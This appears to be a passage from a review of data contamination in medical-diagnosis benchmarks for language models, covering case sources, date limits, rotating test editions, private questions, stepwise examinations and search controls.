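The Eurorad descriptions may also contain more clues to the diagnosis. Their writers already knew it, and the researchers warn that this may have influenced their choice of terms and emphasis. In 2,894 of the original 4,827 reports, the description stated the diagnosis. The researchers used Llama-3-70B to find and remove these reports, and any that it missed would have raised the Eurorad scores. Llama-3-70B also graded the answers to the Eurorad cases, including its own, and agreed with radiologists on about 88% of a sample of 140 answers.

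Most of these flaws would make the published cases look easier. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B still did almost as well on the hospital cases, so contamination seems unlikely to have affected their scores much, unless the hospital cases were easier for other reasons.

With 60 hospital cases, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 16 points. About 160 cases would give the same chance of detecting a ten-point drop, if the grading were accurate. A large hospital could find that many in its own records.

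### Referral letters from undiagnosed patients

Buckley and colleagues, who created CPC-Bench, also tested their diagnostic system, CaBot, on cases that did not come from journals. For this test, CaBot used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and could search a database of abstracts. The patients had been referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a study run by the US National Institutes of Health for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive investigation. CaBot received only the doctor's referral letter, with identifying details removed.

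| Group of patients | Patients | CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 46 (63.9%) |
| Diagnosed through the network's evaluation | 26 | 13 (50.0%) |
| Diagnosis suggested by a review of records only | 46 | 33 (71.7%) |
| Letter did not mention the diagnosis | 26 | 8 (30.8%) |

The 26 letters in the last row are a different group from the 26 in the second row. They matter most for judging CaBot's ability, because in other letters the referring doctor had already mentioned the diagnosis. If that was true of all the remaining 46 letters, CaBot named the diagnosis in 38 of them (83%). Picking the right suggestion out of a long letter is useful but much easier than thinking of the diagnosis. Here the answer was in the test material, so keeping the letters out of training data could not have prevented the problem.

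The 63.9% is also uncertain because, for the 46 patients in the third row, the network had a leading hypothesis but had not reached a diagnosis through its own evaluation. For these patients, the score measures how often CaBot agreed with the network's experts, who could be wrong too.

CaBot named eight of 26 diagnoses that were not in the letter, which is still impressive because the patients' own doctors had not found them. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 17% to 50%. These answers presumably did not come from memorized letters. They could have come from a published account of the same patient, either in CaBot's training data or found by searching, since doctors often write up rare diseases once they have identified them. Checking for earlier publications about the eight patients would address this.

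The gap between the 30.8% and CaBot's higher scores on journal cases cannot be used to estimate contamination, because CaBot would be less accurate on the referral letters even if it had never been trained on journal articles. A teaching case contains the findings that an expert needs to reach the answer, and its editors have removed much of what is irrelevant. A referral letter may lack the crucial test result because nobody has done the test yet.

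### New questions for MedAgent-R1

Chen and colleagues tested MedAgent-R1, their medical system built on a 7-billion-parameter model, on 100 new questions that physicians wrote about 2025 changes to clinical guidelines. It answered 73.0% correctly, compared with an average of 75.1% on four public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that memorization did not inflate the benchmark scores.

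The conclusion is too strong. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the result is compatible with a drop of 11 points or a gain of 7. The average also combines very different benchmark scores, from 67.9% on MedMCQA to 81.0% on the medical parts of MMLU. Whether 73.0% is lower than expected depends on which benchmarks the new questions resemble in difficulty.

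MedAgent-R1 can also search for evidence while it answers. If its search index included the 2025 guidelines, its score would mainly measure how well it searches and reads. Searching is a good way to answer a medical question, but the score would show little about what the model had memorized from the benchmarks.

In a more relevant experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues replaced the text that the system had retrieved with text retrieved for other questions. Average accuracy on the benchmarks fell from 75.1% to 58.5%, so the system had relied on its searches for many of its answers. They also tested a version rewarded only for correct answers, not for supporting them with evidence. Its accuracy fell much less, from 74.6% to 69.4%.

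This second version answered mostly from what it had stored in its parameters, which could be general medical knowledge or could include memorized questions. Giving it the 100 new questions with its search tool turned off would test memorization better, but it would also get some wrong because its training data were older than the guidelines. Physicians could avoid that problem by writing questions from scratch about medicine that has not changed for years.

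## How benchmark designers guard against contamination

Questions about patients whose cases haven't been published are the least likely to be contaminated, but writing them takes a great deal of physicians' time. Most designers still start from published articles and try to limit how much a model benefits from having trained on them. Some of their safeguards take much more work than others, and most protect against only one or two kinds of exposure.

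### Using only recent cases

The simplest safeguard is to use only articles published after the training cutoff of every model in the test. The hard part is finding out when an article became public. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over this when they built DermCaseQA, a set of questions about skin diseases. To find cases that none of their five models could have trained on, they began with 1,372 reports in PMC's Open Access subset dated 2025 or later.

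The year in the database is usually that of the printed issue, but many journals put an accepted article online weeks or months before assigning it to an issue. The authors may also have posted a preprint, a public version that has not yet been peer reviewed. If the report on the piano tuner is in a March 2025 issue, it might have been on the journal's website since November 2024 and on a preprint server since July 2024. A model with a cutoff in December 2024 could have trained on both versions.

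Chanda and colleagues looked up each report in PubMed and in Crossref, a registry of publications, and took the earliest date on which its text was demonstrably public. This could be the date of online release, PubMed listing, print publication or a preprint. They ignored the dates of submission, revision and acceptance because the text was still private then. To find preprints, they followed links that publishers had registered and searched Crossref for preprints with nearly the same title. They excluded the 96 of 1,372 reports (7.0%) that had been public before 1 January 2025.

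This check takes little effort, because software can query both databases for thousands of articles. It could still miss a conference abstract, a hospital's news story, or a preprint with a different title and no registered link to the article. Early versions probably have a small effect on scores. If a model would solve half the cases without recall, and 7% of all cases had been public before its cutoff, recalling the answers to all of those would raise its score by 3.5 points. Recalling one in five would raise it by 0.7 points. The share of cases with early versions would probably be higher in a test limited to the first month or two after a cutoff.

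A much larger problem was that many questions gave away their own answers. Chanda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the reports as short patient descriptions without the diagnosis, which produced 1,538 candidate questions. When the same model checked them, nearly a third (477) failed, 457 of them because the text revealed the answer. These questions would have been useless however recent the cases were. The date check then removed another 63, leaving 998 questions from 893 reports. The model may have missed some leaks because it was checking its own questions.

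A date limit also has to cover every model in a system that uses several. The five tested models wrote the answers, but in the version with retrieval, a sixth model, Qwen3-235B, planned the searches. Its version number, 2507, probably refers to July 2025. If it had trained on a report from early 2025, it could have searched for that report's diagnosis and passed text about it to the model writing the answer. It also judged which questions had enough retrieved evidence to count in the main comparison, and only 437 of the 998 did.

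Date limits stop working when developers train new models on more recent data. For example, Yan and colleagues list a training data cutoff of March 2025 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so some of DermCaseQA's reports were probably public before then. A designer can drop the older questions for each new model, but that leaves fewer questions in the test each time.

### Replacing the cases regularly

Designers can instead keep adding new cases. For LiveClin, Wang and colleagues plan to replace the entire test every January and July with case reports from the previous six months. For the first edition, they collected the case reports added to PMC's Open Access subset in the first half of 2025, sorted them into 72 disease groups and sampled up to 30 from each. One language model wrote the questions, a second criticized them until they met set standards, and a third rejected any that still looked flawed.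 Physicians then checked the rest. The edition has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

The physicians' review employed 239 people and cost about $42,300. Wang and colleagues estimate that each update will take 11 days and cost $53,500. Quality checks account for $45,000 of that, so new cases are cheap by comparison. Because the physicians rejected so few question sets, their review cost about $900 per rejection. A group with less money might only need to review a sample.

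Open-access case reports do not stay new to models for long. The licences that let Wang and colleagues turn the reports into questions also let others train models on the same reports, and developers who collect text from PMC will pick up the recent articles the next time they do so. The researchers have also made LiveClin's data public, so later models may have been trained on both the source articles and the questions.

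Wang and colleagues rely on the six to eight months that usually pass between the end of data collection for a model and its release. This delay keeps the questions out of training data more reliably than the source articles. Suppose an edition comes out in mid-January 2026, uses reports from July to December 2025, and stays in use until mid-July. A model released in late June with a six-month delay has a cutoff in late December. Its training data cannot include the questions, which were not yet public, but could include every source article. With an eight-month delay, about two-thirds of the articles would still predate the cutoff. Nearly all the cases would be new only to models released soon after an update, unless the researchers scored each model only on reports published after its cutoff.

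Wang and colleagues also run a private leaderboard with 140 new cases a month to catch developers who tune their models to the public questions. A model that did much better on the public set than on the private one would be suspect. But with so few private cases, one month's results would have at least an 80% chance of revealing a gap only if it were about 12 points or more. The published figures are also doubtful, because only two of the 18 monthly scores are possible if 140 cases were each scored once. GPT-5's 36.8% in July, for instance, would require 51.5 correct cases. The paper probably misstates either the scores or the number of cases, so the stable rankings are weak evidence that the monitoring works.

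Full replacement also makes progress hard to measure. Scores may rise from one edition to the next because the new cases are easier, so researchers have to retest older models on each edition, which they cannot do once a company has withdrawn a model.

Yan and colleagues collect cases for LiveMedBench every week from four online medical communities instead of journals: iCliniq, the Student Doctor Network, DXY and Medlive. A thread must contain a reply from a verified physician and make sense without images. One language model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. A second checks whether the story contains enough information and compares the advice with guidelines and PubMed articles, and a third checks that everything in the final text came from the thread. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 50 cases. This must have cost far less than LiveClin's review, but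 it provides much weaker assurance about the cases they didn't review.

The second model discards a case if the evidence it retrieves contradicts any part of the advice. This removes bad advice, but it may also remove good advice that is newer than the literature, which a continually updated test should include.

Weekly collection also gives only partial protection, because the old cases stay in the test. The 2,756 cases were posted over about three years, starting in January 2023, which is roughly 17 a week. Three months after a model's training cutoff, the test would contain only about 220 cases posted since that cutoff. A score on the full set also includes older cases that the model may have trained on, so "contamination-free" in the paper's title fits only the newer cases.

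### Keeping the questions private

SDBench and CPC-Bench both keep material private, but from different people. Nori and colleagues hid SDBench's 56 most recent cases from the team developing MAI-DxO, who ran nothing on them until the design was final. This prevented the team from tuning the system to those cases, but the underlying models could still have trained on the articles the cases came from.

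On *SDBench*, the website for the released benchmark, Nori, Daswani and colleagues now report results on the validation and test sets combined. If these sets are the same size as in the preprint, the hidden test cases make up only 18% of the total, and a system tuned to the validation cases could score well overall without doing well on the hidden ones. Researchers should therefore report the two sets separately.

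Buckley and colleagues keep the CPC-Bench questions private. Researchers can register and submit a model for testing on the private version, and the scores are published on a leaderboard. The team also plans to release 100 recent cases, with the *NEJM*'s permission, along with 4,735 questions. Anyone testing a model after that release will need to treat those questions as public.

The journal has already published the cases and their diagnoses, so keeping the benchmark private protects little more than the wording of the questions and the notes that ten physicians added to the cases. Privacy also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the benchmark's style of question. However, the benchmark's website publishes CaBot's discussions of 15 cases, and later training corpora may include them.

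Restricting access is a weaker form of secrecy. Researchers now need a licence from the *NEJM* to use SDBench's journal cases. Nori and colleagues also offer cases from MIMIC, a database of hospital records with identifying details removed. Users must complete training and sign an agreement before downloading them. These records never appeared in a journal, so they avoid most of the problems with CPCs. But researchers with access can train models on them, and Me-LLaMA was trained on MIMIC notes. The only SDBench cases open to everyone are five invented ones for trying out the software.

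Running a test also sends the cases to whoever hosts the model. The model being tested usually receives only the question, but a model grading the answer also needs the diagnosis. In the SDBench preprint, OpenAI's o3 graded answers and OpenAI's o4-mini responded to requests for findings. Both had the complete file for each case, including the 56 hidden ones.

Sending a case to a company's model causes contamination only if the company keeps the text and trains a later model on it, because answering a question does not change a model's parameters. The contract determines whether the company may do so. This adds little risk for published CPCs but more for unpublished hospital cases, where the stored copy could be the first to leave the hospital. A designer can avoid the problem by running open models on local computers, as Chanda and colleagues did with four of their five models. Testing a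 model available only online requires sending the questions, but the designer can keep the answers private by grading with a local model.

### Turning an article into an examination

SDBench and VivaBench rework articles so that the model has to request the findings. In SDBench, the model starts with a short summary. A second model, called the gatekeeper, looks up each request in the full case and reveals only what a doctor would learn from that question or test.

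Models and physicians often asked for tests that the article did not mention. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this revealed that the original doctors had not ordered the test, so whoever asked for it was probably on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

In VivaBench, Chiu and colleagues sorted each report into history, physical examination, imaging and laboratory results. If a model asks for a standard blood test that the report leaves out, it receives a normal result. For other missing investigations, it receives the reply "not available". Chiu and colleagues chose this reply to prevent leaks, but experience with SDBench suggests that it causes one by revealing which investigations the report contains.

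Inventing results risks leaking the diagnosis, because the gatekeeper has access to it. Suppose the report on the piano tuner mentions no CT scan of the chest, and the model orders one. A realistic result would show the aneurysm and reveal the diagnosis, although the original doctors had to work without the scan. Nori and colleagues asked physicians to review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. Even with no leaks in 508 responses, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Physicians taking the test made about 14 requests per case, so up to one case in 12 might contain a leak.

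Neither format prevents a model from recognizing a case it has memorized. One SDBench summary describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. The location and exact hematocrit could be enough to identify the article, although a good doctor would also find them useful. A model that recognized the case could give the diagnosis without ordering any tests, which would make it look more efficient than other models.

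Revealing a case step by step can help to detect recall. Buckley and colleagues gave o3 and GPT-4o the findings in 377 CPCs in order, with about eight steps per case. After the first step, o3 listed the right diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. These figures are upper limits on how often the models recalled the diagnosis from the first step, since some of the right answers must have come from reasoning. The models could still have recognized other cases later, once more distinctive details appeared.

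SDBench could provide a similar check, because MAI-DxO has a mode that answers from the summary alone. In this mode it has few findings to reason from, so if it were much more accurate on old cases than on new ones, recall would be a likely explanation.

Reworking also produces new material that can leak into training data. Chiu and colleagues have published all of VivaBench, including the diagnoses, so that anyone can use it. Later models may train on the findings and answers in exactly the form the test uses.

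The CLEVER evaluation avoids source articles by using 500 cases written from scratch. A model has no published report of these patients to recall, unless a writer based a case closely on one. The main drawback is the labour. When Wang and colleagues had physicians write questions from case reports by hand, 100 reports took 189 hours and cost about $4,500, compared with $244 for the automated method. At the physicians' rate, 500 cases would cost about $23,000, and inventing the patients as well would probably take longer.

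Cases written by hand may also be too easy. Three older models all answered 38.5% of the physicians' questions correctly, but only 5.5% of those from the automated method. An invented patient is likely to have the typical signs of a disease, whereas journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual. New cases can also enter training data once they are made public.

### Stopping a model from finding the article

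A model that can search the web can find an article during the test, even if it has not memorized the article in training. The safeguards described so far would prevent this only if no article about the patient exists. Date limits and regular updates do not help, because a report published last week is as easy to find as one from 2015. Comparing scores on old and new cases would not reveal the problem either, because search would raise both.

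Finding the source articles could raise a model's score substantially. If a model would solve 60% of cases unaided and finds the source article for 30% of them, its score rises to 72%. Nori and colleagues addressed the same risk among the physicians in their study by barring them from using search engines, because the NEJM cases are online.

The surest protection is to turn search off, as Buckley, Crowe and colleagues did when they tested Llama on CPCs. But this also removes legitimate help, and doctors are likely to use these systems with search on. A better way to test such systems is to let them search only a closed collection of documents that cannot contain the source article.

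Chanda and colleagues built a search system, CORA, for DermCaseQA. It could search 7,936 dermatology case reports published between 2004 and 2024, while the questions came from reports that became public later. On the 437 questions in the main comparison, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and that of Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, from 37.5% to 60.2%. CORA cannot have found the source reports, so most of the gain probably came from reports on similar patients, though the model that planned the searches may have memorized a few cases.

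CaBot needs a different method, because its collection covers the same journals and years as the test. Buckley and colleagues therefore exclude each case's own entry from the abstracts CaBot searches. CaBot also retrieves two similar cases from a set of more than 6,000 as examples of expert reasoning, so the case must be left out of that set too. A later review that describes the same patient could still be in the collection, but abstracts are short and seldom include such detail.

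Live web search is much harder to control. A designer can block the journal's website and PubMed, but copies may remain in university repositories, on teaching sites and in news stories. If researchers save a list of the pages the model opens, they can count how often it found the source article or a retelling, and report its accuracy with and without those cases. This comparison is imperfect because those cases may have been easier than the others, but readers would at least know how common the problem was.

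### Disclosing what remains

Some designers cannot use any of these methods, for example because their field has too few recent cases, but they can still tell readers so. AudiologyBench, a test on hearing disorders, states that none of its cases dates from after the models' training. Readers then know that its scores may partly reflect recall and that splitting the cases by date would not show how much.

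Such a statement is easy to make but doesn't correct the results. Designers would help more by also publishing the source article for each question, the date its text first became public, the cutoff of every model involved, and whether the models could search. Other researchers could then remove the exposed cases themselves. For instance, if DermCaseQA's dates were available for each question, someone testing a model with a March 2025 cutoff could keep only the questions whose text became public later.

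The table shows how well each safeguard protects against the two kinds of exposure in training and against a model finding the article during the test.

| Safeguard | Test question in the training data | Source article in the training data | Article found during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date limit | Prevented for models with earlier cutoffs | Prevented for models with earlier cutoffs, apart from early versions that the check missed | Not prevented |
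| Regular replacement | Prevented if each edition is replaced before models trained on it come out | Prevented only for cases published after the model's cutoff | Not prevented |
| Private questions | Prevented unless someone with access keeps or shares them | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Stepwise examination | Not prevented once the cases are public | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Cases written from scratch and kept private | Prevented | Prevented, because there is no article | Prevented |
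| Search turned off | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Closed collection without the source article | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented, apart from retellings in the collection |
| Disclosure | Not prevented, but readers can allow for it | Not prevented, but readers can allow for it | Not prevented, but readers can allow for it |
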